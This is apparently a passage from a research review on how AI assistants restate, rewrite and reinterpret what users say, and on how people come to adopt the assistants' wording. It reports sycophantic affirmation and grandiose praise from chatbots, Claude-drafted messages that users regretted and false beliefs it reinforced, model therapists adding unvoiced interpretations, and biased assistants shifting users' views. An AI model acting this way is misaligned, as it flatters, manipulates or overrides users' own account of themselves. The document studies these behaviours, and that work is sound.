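Telling the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect on the 13 style markers by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. With this instruction, the average effect fell to 0.37 for GPT-5.4, 0.93 for Claude and 0.97 for Gemini. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when told to improve them (0.60) than Claude or Gemini did when told to preserve the voice.

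The instruction worked much better for some markers than for others. The models almost stopped dropping event clauses, and the increase in abstract nouns shrank by 76%. But they kept removing causal connectives and adding retrospective phrases. The effects on first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") shrank by only about 10% to 15%.

Van Nuenen suggests that such an instruction limits what models add more effectively than what they remove. The pronoun results fit this, but the stance marker results don't, because the models kept adding hindsight and nearly stopped removing event clauses. A more specific instruction, such as "keep every 'because' and don't add any reflections", might work better, though this study didn't test one.

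Individual stories can also lose their voice when the average effect is near zero. Suppose one writer uses two contractions, another uses ten, and a model gives both six. The average is six before and after, so d is 0, but neither writer sounds the same as before. The figure of −0.01 for event clauses could likewise be the average of opposite changes in individual stories.

Claude may have done something similar, giving many writers much the same "personal" voice while trying to keep each writer's own. When told to preserve the voice, it stayed closer to the originals on average, but its rewrites became more like each other. Their spread was narrower than that of the originals on 95% of 58 style features, compared with 78% when Claude was told to improve the text. Someone who reads only their own rewrite couldn't notice this.

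### What a similarity score can and cannot detect

Van Nuenen used the embedding model MiniLM-L6-v2 and took similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 to mean that the content had been preserved. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same model to argue that meaning had changed. Sourati and colleagues, like van Nuenen, concluded that the content had been preserved, because a different embedding model gave scores above 0.95 for 87% of their rewrites.

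Van Nuenen compared the rewrites with different things than Abdulhai and colleagues did, so their measurements don't conflict, but the researchers disagree about what the distance means. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers too often treat such distances as direct measures of a concept without checking them. An embedding mixes what a researcher wants to measure with topic, style and length, and the similarity score doesn't separate them.

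Both conclusions about meaning could therefore be wrong. The essays may have moved in a common direction partly because the models made them all more formal, and the stories may have scored highly only because they kept their topic. A high score does make it unlikely that a rewrite describes a different event or leaves out most of the story.

Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a simple geometric reason why a reversed meaning can score well. Imagine an embedding with a large part for the topic and wording of a sentence, and a small part for whether the user wants to stop. The large part has length 1. The small part is +0.2 if the user wants to carry on and −0.2 if they want to stop (the numbers are invented). Changing "I don't want to stop" to "I want to stop" leaves the large part as it was and flips the small one. The similarity to the original is

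(1 − 0.2²) / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.96 / 1.04 ≈ 0.92.

A faithful paraphrase, such as "I'd rather carry on", keeps the small part but changes the wording. If the large parts now have a similarity of 0.9, the result is

(0.9 + 0.2²) / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.94 / 1.04 ≈ 0.90.

The reversal scores higher than the faithful paraphrase. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, and Lin offers the geometry as an illustration without claiming that it explains how any particular model behaves.

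Similar failures occur in practice. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a filter meant to flag rewrites that change the meaning of an instruction. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, yet its similarity score was 0.96. The filter flagged none of 56 harmful changes, all of which scored above 0.83. Its scores were especially poor at detecting weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", which resemble the changes in certainty that matter in a restatement.

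Frias also found that some embedding models do better. When a reversal and a paraphrase changed about the same number of words, the two best setups scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type. Ordinary edits are harder to judge because a reversal usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase changes most of the words.

MiniLM itself has uneven results. Lin tested it on short sentences about things a person had seen, each paired with a faithful paraphrase and with a version that changed the meaning but hardly any words. MiniLM always scored the paraphrase higher when the other version reversed whether the person had seen the thing at all. It never did when the other version changed how long the experience lasted, whether the thing moved, where it was, or whether the person could control it. The change in control was also a negation,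 between "I could" and "I could not", so MiniLM's scores reflect some negations but can't be relied on to reveal them.

The embeddings often still contained the missing information. Lin trained simple classifiers on MiniLM's embeddings, and they identified the right meaning 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps explain how Tsirtsis and colleagues' classifiers could use embeddings to find reversed opinions.

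Lin and Frias mostly tested single sentences. In a story of 244 words, one changed motive would probably affect the score even less. MiniLM also may not process the end of the story. It cuts off texts after 256 word pieces by default, according to its documentation, which luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. Word pieces are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, so a story of 244 words can easily exceed the limit. Unless van Nuenen changed the default or split the stories, the scores leave out many of their endings, where a narrator is most likely to look back. Essays can exceed the limit too, though Abdulhai and colleagues found similar shifts with other embedding models.

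Better embedding models may not solve the problem for hedges. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training them on sets of three sentences, such as "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school". The training moves the negated sentence away from the first and the hedged one towards it. A model trained this way should be better at detecting a reversal but might be worse at detecting a lost "probably".

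### What the storytellers could settle

The people who told the stories could settle whether the models' versions kept their meaning, but neither study asked them. For illustrations of people's experiences, Lin recommends asking contributors what a picture gets right, gets wrong or can't represent. Doing the same for stories would probably require a new study, since van Nuenen's stories came from an existing collection.

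Before seeing any rewrite, the storytellers would write down why they acted as they did, how they feel about it now, and which points matter most to them. They would then read four versions of their story without knowing where each came from. One would be a model's rewrite, and another would be their own second draft. A third would keep almost all the original words but change a motive or remove a "not", and a fourth would use new words while keeping the meaning as close to the original as possible.

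For each passage, storytellers would choose between "this is what I said", "this is true, but I didn't say it" and "this is wrong". The middle option matters because a rewrite can contain a correct guess, and a storyteller who recognises it as true may forget that it wasn't in the original. Storytellers should also rate accuracy separately from how much they like the text, since Yang and colleagues' participants felt better after reading versions that they found less authentic.

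The version with the planted change would show how carefully people read. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually left the model's version of their opinion unchanged, and storytellers might do the same. If someone approves a version that gives the wrong motive, their approval of the model's rewrite is weak evidence that the rewrite is faithful.

Researchers could then compare the storytellers' judgments with the similarity scores. If the versions they called wrong scored clearly lower than the ones they accepted, van Nuenen's use of the score would be reasonable. If versions with planted changes scored higher than the storytellers' own second drafts, which seems quite likely given Frias's results, a score of 0.90 would be no evidence that a version had kept a motive or a "not". Repeating the test with essays would show whether the essay writers consider the shifts that Abdulhai and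 colleagues measured to be changes in meaning.

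## Identifying added interpretation in conversations

Unlike the people whose stories van Nuenen's models rewrote, a user in a chat can object in the next message. A coder can also check the log to see whether the user or the assistant first named a feeling or a motive.

### How to code a chat log

A coder can work through a log in four steps.

1. Mark every assistant message that restates something the user said.
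2. Label each restatement as repetition, simple reflection, complex reflection or interpretation, and copy out any words that add meaning.
3. Search the conversation up to that point and record whether the user had already named the feeling or motive.
4. Record whether the user's next message confirms the restatement, corrects it, ignores it or repeats its new wording.

For the first step, Moore and colleagues have published a codebook that usefully excludes messages in which the assistant summarises itself, echoes only a word or short phrase, or drafts something for the user to send to someone else. It also excludes summaries the user asked for, which a coder can check like any other summary.

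The table gives a working test for each label, with invented replies to the message about Mum.

| Label | Test | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Keeps the user's words, apart from changes such as "I" to "you" | "You just want to be asked how you are." |
| Simple reflection | Changes the words but adds little or no meaning | "Doing all the organising has worn you out." |
| Complex reflection | Adds a feeling, wish or emphasis to the situation the user described | "You feel invisible in all this." |
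| Interpretation | Adds a cause, a purpose, an origin or a link to another part of the user's life | "You took this on because you like to feel needed." |

"You resent your brother" is still a complex reflection by these tests, but "You resent your brother because your mother always preferred him" is an interpretation.

The test for interpretation comes from *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models conduct therapy. The researchers had a model classify therapists' turns and told it to look for a claim the client hadn't made, such as a new cause or purpose. The claim counts even if it is phrased as a question.

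The rule stops counting a link as interpretation once either speaker has voiced it in the session, an exception that a coder of chat logs should drop. Suppose the assistant guesses that the user likes to feel needed, and the user doesn't respond to the idea. If the assistant later writes "since you do this to feel needed", a coder applying the exception would treat the assistant's guess as something it had understood from the user.

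The third step requires reading everything before the restatement, because a user who wrote "I'm furious with my brother" an hour earlier has already expressed something close to resentment. If the assistant introduced the word "resent" and the user picked it up later, the record should still attribute it to the assistant.

For the fourth step, suppose the assistant has just written "You resent your brother." A reply of "Yes, I suppose" weakly confirms it, and is worth recording separately from a yes that the user backs up with their own details. "It isn't him, it's that nobody asks" is a correction. "Can you help me text him?" ignores the restatement without accepting it. "I think the resentment has been building for years" repeats the assistant's wording, but finding out whether the user keeps the idea takes a different kind of test.

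Coders should label the restatement before they read the user's reply. Otherwise they will judge the same restatement as more faithful if the user accepted it than if the user corrected it.

Some corrections don't appear in the final transcript. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit an earlier message or ask for a new response. Moore and colleagues analysed one branch of each conversation, normally the one that was current when the user exported it. A user who reads "You resent your brother" and then rewords their original message has corrected the assistant, but a researcher can see this only by comparing the branches.

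The rate of added interpretation depends on whether the coder divides by all of the assistant's messages or only by those that restate what the user said. If 60 of 200 messages are restatements, and 15 of those add a feeling or motive the user hadn't named, the rate is 7.5% of messages but 25% of restatements. Published studies use both denominators.

### Reflective summaries in the logs of people who reported harm

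Even the first step is hard to do at scale. In a March 2026 study, Moore and colleagues applied 28 codes to the 391,562 messages in 19 participants' logs. One code marks reflective summaries, which the researchers class as a form of sycophancy, meaning behaviour that affirms or flatters the user. They found reflective summaries in 36.3% of chatbot messages, but this is an average over participants, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as the one with 121,415.

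The researchers had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to read each message along with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well it fitted each code. For reflective summaries, they set the cutoff at 9.

To validate the labels, three researchers each labelled 20 messages per code, ten that the model had flagged and ten drawn at random, without seeing the model's answers. They agreed well with each other about reflective summaries, with a kappa of 0.739. The model's agreement with their majority was only 0.355, compared with 0.566 for all the codes together. The model flagged all three messages that most of the researchers considered reflective summaries, but also six that they didn't.

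If only a third of the flagged messages are reflective summaries, the true rate is about 12%. Nine flagged messages are too few to estimate that fraction precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%, which would put the rate between about 3% and 25%. The human raters may also have made mistakes. The researchers reviewed one message that all three raters had rejected and thought the model was perhaps right to flag it. Still, the 36.3% rate based on the model's flags is probably too high.

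The paper's text describes reflective summaries as the most common sycophancy code, but its appendix table ranks them third, at 36.3% of chatbot messages. Positive affirmation, such as telling users they are on the right track, appeared in 65.0%, and claims that the user or their ideas had grand significance appeared in 37.5%. The gap between second and third place means little, because the researchers confirmed only four of the 13 sampled messages that the model had flagged for grand significance.

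Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased what a user had said, extrapolated from it and told the user how important it was. In one example, a user mentioned the idea that an AI's inability to feel stillness could be a bar to sentience. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

The study doesn't report how often chatbots combined a summary with extrapolation and praise. The 36.3% rate for reflective summaries mostly measures how often chatbots summarised users. It is little evidence of how often they added something, because the codebook excludes restatements that add new content or go well beyond the original. For example, it excludes "It sounds like an incredibly painful and unfair experience". A coder following the four steps would include that sentence, and would label it a complex reflection unless the user had already called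 the experience painful and unfair.

The rate also can't be generalised to ordinary users. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They also chose which behaviours to code partly because those behaviours were common in these logs. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The study had no comparison group of people who had used chatbots without harm. Such people might well receive just as many summaries, since summarising what someone said is a normal way to show you've understood it.

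None of the 28 codes records whether the user confirmed or corrected a restatement, and the researchers won't release the logs in full. They have released the codebook and the software that applies it, so someone with other logs could add the missing codes.

### Interpretation by models acting as therapists

Baldo and colleagues at the digital health company Sword Health come closer to measuring added meaning because they code interpretation separately. Their August 2026 study sorts what therapists do into ten "moves", such as asking a question, setting a goal or teaching a skill. One move, "shared understanding", covers reflecting, paraphrasing or validating what the client said without adding a new explanation. Another, "interpretation", covers the therapist's own hypotheses about a meaning, cause or pattern.

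Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the scheme labelled 2,620 therapist turns from 19 human sessions and 36 simulated ones. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.652 for shared understanding but only 0.454 for interpretation. The counts suggest that about 7% of the turns contained an interpretation. At that rate, when one psychologist marked a turn as interpretation, another would have agreed only about half the time (0.07 + 0.454 × 0.93 ≈ 0.49). The same calculation for shared understanding gives about 82%.

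Part of this difference arises because shared understanding is so common that two people will often mark it in the same turn by chance. But trained clinicians still often disagree about whether a therapist has added an interpretation. At least two people should therefore code each chat log and report their agreement on this label separately, since overall agreement can be good even when agreement on this label is poor. Copying out the added words also lets later readers check the decision.

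For the rest of the study, Baldo and colleagues used a classifier built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which labelled each turn five times and took a majority vote. Its agreement with the psychologists on interpretation was 0.539, slightly higher than the psychologists' agreement with one another.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two settings. In one, the model read a real session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it conducted a whole session with a client played by another model. They ran both settings with and without the moves as tools (functions the model can call). With the tools, the model had to choose at least one move before each reply, and then received short instructions for carrying it out.

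The table shows the share of therapist turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. A turn can contain more than one.

| Who wrote the turns | Shared understanding | Interpretation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 56.6% | 3.4% | 27.4% |
| Models continuing human sessions | 18.2% | 1.6% | 64.4% |
| The same, with tools | 36.4% | 4.3% | 44.1% |
| Models leading simulated sessions | 44.8% | 14.3% | 46.0% |
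| The same, with tools | 49.4% | 14.3% | 43.2% |

When the models continued a human session, they reflected about a third as often as the clinicians, interpreted less, and mostly asked questions. When they led the session, they offered an interpretation in one of every seven turns, about four times the clinicians' rate.

Offering the moves as tools reduced the average gap between the models' rates and the clinicians' from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points, while putting the same descriptions in the prompt reduced it only to 7.3. Most of the improvement came from models asking fewer questions and reflecting more. The tools did not reduce how often models added interpretation in the simulated sessions, and they raised that rate from 1.6% to 4.3% when models continued human sessions.

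The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. When continuing human sessions, GLM 5.2 interpreted about as often as the clinicians, while the other two rarely did. One of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, interpreted more than the clinicians when it led the session.

It isn't clear why the models interpreted so much more when they led the session. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied more on the role of clinician when they had no human example to follow, but call this inconclusive. The prompt told the models to explore underlying emotions and "connect to patterns", which encourages interpretation. It can't be the whole explanation, since Baldo and colleagues describe using it in both settings, but a human therapist's earlier turns may have limited its effect. The models also had notes on the simulated client's previous sessions, which gave them more to connect.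 No human clinician treated the simulated clients, so nobody knows whether one would have kept to 3.4%.

The human sessions were also mostly cognitive and behavioural therapy. Psychoanalysts, who often connect a client's experience to another time or place, would probably interpret more.

The gap in shared understanding is easier to explain. The clinicians were speaking, and the classifier was instructed to count even a lone "okay" as shared understanding. The models wrote their replies under a prompt that limited them to two sentences and one action per turn. A therapist can say "That sounds exhausting. When did it start?", but a model that followed the prompt had to choose between the reflection and the question.

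The prompt also barred the models from quoting clients' words back to them, and the instructions for the shared understanding tool required them to always paraphrase. These rules may make conversation more natural, but they exclude repetition, the form of restatement least likely to change what someone said. So the study can't show how often models would keep a client's own words if allowed to.

The rates for interpretation probably understate how much the models added. The tool's instructions told models to choose interpretation if they added any meaning, "even if it feels like a natural extension", but the classifier was instructed to use that label only in clear cases. "You feel invisible in all this" could easily pass as shared understanding under the classifier's rule, though the user said nothing like it.

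When checking a log, it is safer to ask whether the user said something than whether they could have said it. The tool's description also includes a quick test for shared understanding, "Could the person have said this about themselves?", but that test is too lenient for checking a log. A paraphrase that added "I resent my brother" would pass if the user could have said it, even though they didn't.

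### Complex reflections from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

*AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with therapists, using transcripts of YouTube demonstration videos in which experts had labelled reflections as simple or complex. A custom prompt that made GPT-4 reason step by step increased its reflections and reduced its inappropriate advice, though the effect on advice was small (d = −0.26). GPT-4 still performed slightly worse than the therapists overall and had trouble with complex emotions.

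The comparison of overall quality is weaker than the study's term "user-perceived quality" suggests, because a program predicted the ratings for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had only 133 original dialogues for developing that program, so they had GPT-4 write more than three quarters of the final 598.

More recent models add meaning in most of their reflections, at least when they act as counsellors. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three counsellors built on GPT-5.2 with simulated clients who smoked. Two had instructions to follow motivational interviewing principles, and a language model coded 86% to 96% of their reflections as complex.

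The third counsellor had instructions to persuade and confront its clients, which motivational interviewing forbids, but 65% to 68% of its reflections were still complex. A confrontational reflection such as "So your cigarettes matter more to you than your children" can count as complex because it adds plenty of meaning to what the client said. Zhu and colleagues warn that a higher share of complex reflections doesn't necessarily mean better counselling. It also doesn't mean that the restatements are more faithful.

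These shares are percentages of all reflections, whereas the 14.3% that Baldo and colleagues found for interpretation is a percentage of all turns, so the figures can't be compared directly. The studies also use different labels. "You feel invisible in all this" is a complex reflection in motivational interviewing but could be labelled shared understanding in the scheme of ten moves. A model with a low rate of interpretation may therefore still add to what people said.

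### Counting the feelings an assistant names first

The third step of the procedure, checking whether the user had already named the feeling, resembles a metric called the Interpretive Override Score. Kim's *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* defines it as the share of turns in which a system interprets the user's emotions before the user does. Kim developed it in 2026 as part of an argument for people's right to remain the ultimate interpreters of their own emotions, a right described in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*.

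"You resent your brother" would count towards the score because the user hadn't mentioned resentment, but "You're tired of organising everything" wouldn't, because the user had said so. Correct guesses count the same as wrong ones, which is sensible if the concern is who gets to name the feeling first. Someone who describes events and never names a feeling will produce a high score with almost any sympathetic assistant, so a fair comparison of two assistants needs similar users.

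In a simulation, Kim added a notification and an opt-out, and the score fell from 32.4% to 14.1%. An opt-out is almost bound to lower the score, because a system that has stopped interpreting someone's feelings can't interpret them before that person has expressed them. The size of the fall presumably depends on how many simulated users opted out. Real users might rarely opt out, especially if they like being understood without having to explain themselves.

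Kim also proposed an After-correction Misalignment Rate, which, judging by its name, measures how far a system still misreads users after they correct it. Coders can check for something similar by reading past each correction to see whether the assistant drops its interpretation. If a user writes "It isn't him, it's that nobody asks" and the assistant later brings up the resentment again, the correction had no effect.

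Kim acknowledges that the Interpretive Override Score misses restatements that only tidy what someone said. Suppose the assistant had replied, "You're tired from organising your mum's care, and you'd like more acknowledgement." The only feeling it names is tiredness, which the user named first, so the reply adds nothing to the score. But it leaves out the brother, the worry about overreacting and the statement that the user doesn't want to stop. It also replaces the wish "to be asked how I am" with a wish for "acknowledgement", which a thank-you card could satisfy without anyone asking how the user is.

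According to Kim, tidying is harder to detect than escalation because it passes through content filters. Kim also describes "quiet editorial replacement" as the most common pattern in data from Stanford, apparently the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, but their results don't show this. Positive affirmation was far more common than reflective summaries, and none of the codes records which of a user's words a summary replaced. Tidying may still be the more common problem in ordinary use, where a chatbot has fewer occasions to tell people that their ideas will change the world.

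A coder using the four labels can also miss tidying, since they might reasonably call the reply about acknowledgement a simple reflection. To catch it, the coder also has to check how much of the message the reply covers and whether it keeps the hedges, as with any other summary. This reply keeps one of the message's six points and part of another.

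## Testing whether people take over the assistant's wording

People adopt an assistant's wording or interpretation when they later use it as their own. If an assistant introduces the word "resentment" and the user immediately replies, "I think the resentment has been building for years," the user may only be keeping the conversation going. But if the user tells a friend the following week that they resent their brother, and had never thought of it that way before the chat, the assistant's reply has changed how they describe their family. A chat log can't show this because it doesn't include the conversation with the friend.

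Most studies measure something easier than whether people take over the assistant's wording. A person can fail to notice a change, accept the text, feel that it is theirs, or adopt its wording later, and each of these needs its own test.

| Outcome | How to test for it | Example after the reply about resentment |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice | Ask the person to mark anything they didn't say | The user leaves "resent" unmarked |
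| Accepting | Let the person edit, reject or send the text | The user pastes the reply into a message to a cousin |
| Ownership | Ask how far the text feels like theirs | The user gives it 4 out of 5 |
| Adoption | Ask for the story again later, without showing the text | The user tells a friend, "I resent my brother" |

These outcomes don't always occur together. One user might notice every change, send the text anyway because it is polite enough, and never think about it again. Another might delete "resent" immediately but decide a few days later that it was the right word.

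### Failing to notice a change

Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another. In the original experiment, people chose between faces and the experimenters secretly swapped their choices. People missed 87% of the swaps, and some gave confident reasons for choices they had never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same thing with text.

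Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one in each pair. In half of the trials, they also had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one answer. This was usually the answer they had chosen, but in four trials per person it was the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person had chosen an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

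The remaining 91% probably overstates how often people noticed nothing. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote, without being prompted, that this wasn't the answer they had selected, so someone who found the answer odd but carried on was counted as not noticing. In all, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they hadn't objected to any of their four swaps.

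Many of the choices also seem to have been nearly arbitrary. Participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. A slight preference between two answers about Lucifer is easy to forget. People are better at noticing changes to views they care about, and in an earlier experiment on moral attitudes they caught between a third and a half of the swaps. They should do better still with an account of their own family. But Wu replaced the whole answer, while a restatement may change only one word in an otherwise correct paragraph, which may be harder to notice.

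Nobody in this experiment wrote the texts they were judging or had to use them later, so it provides little evidence about whether people adopt an assistant's wording. The older experiments that Wu cites are more relevant. When experimenters swapped the face people had picked for another, people's later choices shifted towards the face they had supposedly picked. Secretly reversing people's answers to political questions also shifted how they intended to vote. If restatements work in the same way, a user who doesn't correct "resent" may start to act on it. But telling people what they chose a minute ago is different from telling them what they feel about a brother they have known all their life.

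### Accepting a text and sending it

People accept most of what an assistant writes for them, as writers did in Röttger and colleagues' main study when the assistant wrote up their political opinions. But acceptance is a poor measure of faithfulness. In a follow-up with 769 new writers, AI paragraphs tended to make writers seem more extreme than their own paragraphs did, by an average of 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had the assistant produce several versions, predicted how extreme each would seem to readers, and showed the writer the one closest to their own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points.

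Writers liked the more faithful paragraphs less, preferring the AI's version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. This is probably because the new paragraphs also sounded less confident and less clear, and writers like the AI to make them sound more confident and clearer. In the main study, writers had said they would mostly dislike seeming more extreme, rating it 35 out of 100 for acceptability. Apparently they couldn't get the added confidence without some added extremity, and they accepted both. A company that chose between the two systems by asking which paragraphs users prefer would pick the less faithful one.

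Some users regret a text once they have sent it. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models read and labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations. The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users wrote but are not exact quotations.

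In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached personal messages that users sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. The users came back to say they regretted sending them, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients had blocked or rejected the sender, and some quarrels had got worse.

The study found regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in about 270 of its 1.5 million conversations, or 0.018%. This rate covers more than sending messages, and it is probably too low, because the method could detect regret only if users returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Most people whose message ends a relationship presumably don't. The study also doesn't report how many users sent a message Claude drafted and were glad they had, so it can't show how risky sending one is. Many of these users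 had also asked Claude what to say, so Claude was writing a script for them rather than restating something they had written.

Regret is also nearly the opposite of adoption. A user who writes "it wasn't me" is disowning the words, while one who has adopted them has no reason to complain and would not be counted. Sharma and colleagues also found cases, in 0.048% of conversations, in which users seemed to have come to believe something false that Claude had supported. Most of these users went on believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. This is closer to adopting an interpretation, although many of the beliefs were about surveillance, fraud or other people's hidden feelings rather than the users' own feelings. The evidence also ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show whether users still held these beliefs later.

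### Feeling that a text is one's own

Yang and colleagues recruited 28 people in the summer of 2024 for their study of rewritten accounts of stress. All but one were graduate students, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes writing about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote the account in the first person.

The model worked through several steps that the participants didn't see. It listed the main thoughts and feelings, looked for distorted thinking such as all-or-nothing judgments, questioned it, and replaced it with more balanced thinking. It then identified the writer's values and suggested ways to act on them. Its instructions were to make the final text more positive and motivating but keep the writer's style.

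After writing their own text, participants rated it and their mood. They then read the new text and rated that and their mood again. The table shows the average changes. All scales run from 1 to 5, except emotional intensity, which goes up to 10.

| Measure | Average change | Participants who changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative affect (feeling afraid, upset, ashamed and so on) | −0.61 | 17 of 28 |
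| Emotional intensity | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |
| Positive affect (feeling inspired, determined and so on) | +0.05 | 9 of 28 |
| Fit with the current self | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| Fit with the aspired self | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
| Ownership | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |

The new versions made most people feel less bad but did little to make them feel good, since almost as many people lost positive feelings (eight) as gained them. Participants saw the text as closer to the person they wanted to be than to the person they were.

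The fall in ownership is the largest change on the five-point scales, but the wording of the question almost guaranteed it. Participants rated the statement "I identify this text as my own writing", and they knew that a model had written the second text, so even someone who thought it expressed their feelings well could truthfully disagree. It would be better to ask separately who wrote the words and whether they express what the person means. The lower fit with the current self is harder to dismiss, because a text by someone else can still describe a person well.

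The interviews are more informative than the averages. Several participants felt that the words were their own. One said the suggestions seemed to be "really coming from me", and another compared reading them to hearing their own thoughts. A woman struggling with a past relationship pointed to the word "beneficial". She had never considered the relationship's benefits before reading the sentence, and the word helped her think about it. This is the closest the study comes to showing someone begin to adopt the assistant's wording, and it may well have done her good.

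Other participants changed the words back. One couldn't accept a sentence saying they "commit" to embracing their identity, because they didn't feel confident enough to say it out loud. Another corrected the model's account of a five-hour meeting because it got their meaning wrong. A woman who had described her worry in detail, with metaphors, complained that the model's version smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep" and gave her story a happy ending.

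The two groups overlap. The participant who objected to "commit" was also delighted by "often", which captured a grey area that a flat "I don't" would have missed. The woman who valued "beneficial" disliked it when the text used "I" to announce solutions, and asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" People seem to accept or reject particular phrases. A single ownership rating for a whole text doesn't show this, so studies of adoption should track individual phrases.

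People may also adopt a text they don't feel they own. One participant read the new version aloud and heard themselves affirming that they would do what it described. A text that describes who someone hopes to become may appeal to them because it isn't true yet. Others found the gap between the text and themselves discouraging, and one said that so much positivity made "my dark side seem even darker".

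The study had no control group, so some of the drop in negative feelings could have come from time passing or from finishing writing about something unpleasant. A group that reread their own accounts would have shown how much of the drop to attribute to these causes. Participants edited the text only after they had rated it, so we don't know whether correcting a text restores the sense of ownership. Each person took part in one session of about an hour and never told the story again, so the study can't show whether people kept using "beneficial" or any other word they had picked up after that day.

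### Forgetting whose idea it was

A person who knows today that "resent" was the assistant's word may forget this by next week. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory with 184 people in Britain and the United States.

Participants first came up with half of a set of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and copied the other half from a chatbot. They then turned each idea into a sentence, either alone or with the chatbot. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and then did the same for the sentence itself. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

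| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants did worst when the chatbot supplied the idea and they put it into words. Their answers were less accurate than chance, and in roughly six cases out of ten they mistook the chatbot's idea for their own. Their confidence was only slightly lower, averaging 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything alone.

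Participants may have judged where an idea came from by who they thought wrote the sentence. More than half said they used features of the writing, such as tone and length, as clues. This approach gives the right answer only when the idea and the sentence have the same source, which matches the pattern in the table.

A user might read "you resent your brother" in an assistant's restatement and later explain the resentment to a friend in their own words. If memory works the same way here, rewording the idea would make the user more likely to forget that the assistant suggested it. People can also credit the assistant with their own ideas. When the participant had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, people misidentified whose idea it was 36% of the time, mostly by crediting the chatbot. A user who asks for help with wording may therefore later doubt that the thought was theirs.

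Ideas about plastic waste differ from memories of one's own life. Someone who has been quietly furious with their brother for years has plenty of other evidence about where the feeling came from. Zindulka and colleagues suspect that summaries and paraphrases might make the source even harder to identify, since they build on the person's own text, and that tasks requiring personal reasoning might make it easier. Restating a personal story involves both, but they didn't test either possibility.

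People can forget where an idea came from without adopting it. The participants only had to recognise sentences on a screen, and most have probably never mentioned eco-friendly materials again. People can also adopt a phrase and remember where they got it, as when someone says "my therapist calls it catastrophising".

### Changing one's mind without using the words

Deleting a suggestion may not undo its effect. Researchers at Cornell University, including Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, had people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. They biased an AI assistant towards one side and had it offer sentence completions to some of the participants. If a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Constitution.

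*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, covers two experiments with 2,582 participants. After writing, participants rated their own position from 1 to 5. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who hadn't. People who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also shifted.

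That last group chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. But people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than most, which should make them end up further from its side rather than closer. This makes the finding more convincing than such comparisons usually are.

An earlier experiment found a similar effect with an older model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. A biased assistant changed both what they wrote and their answers to a survey afterwards.

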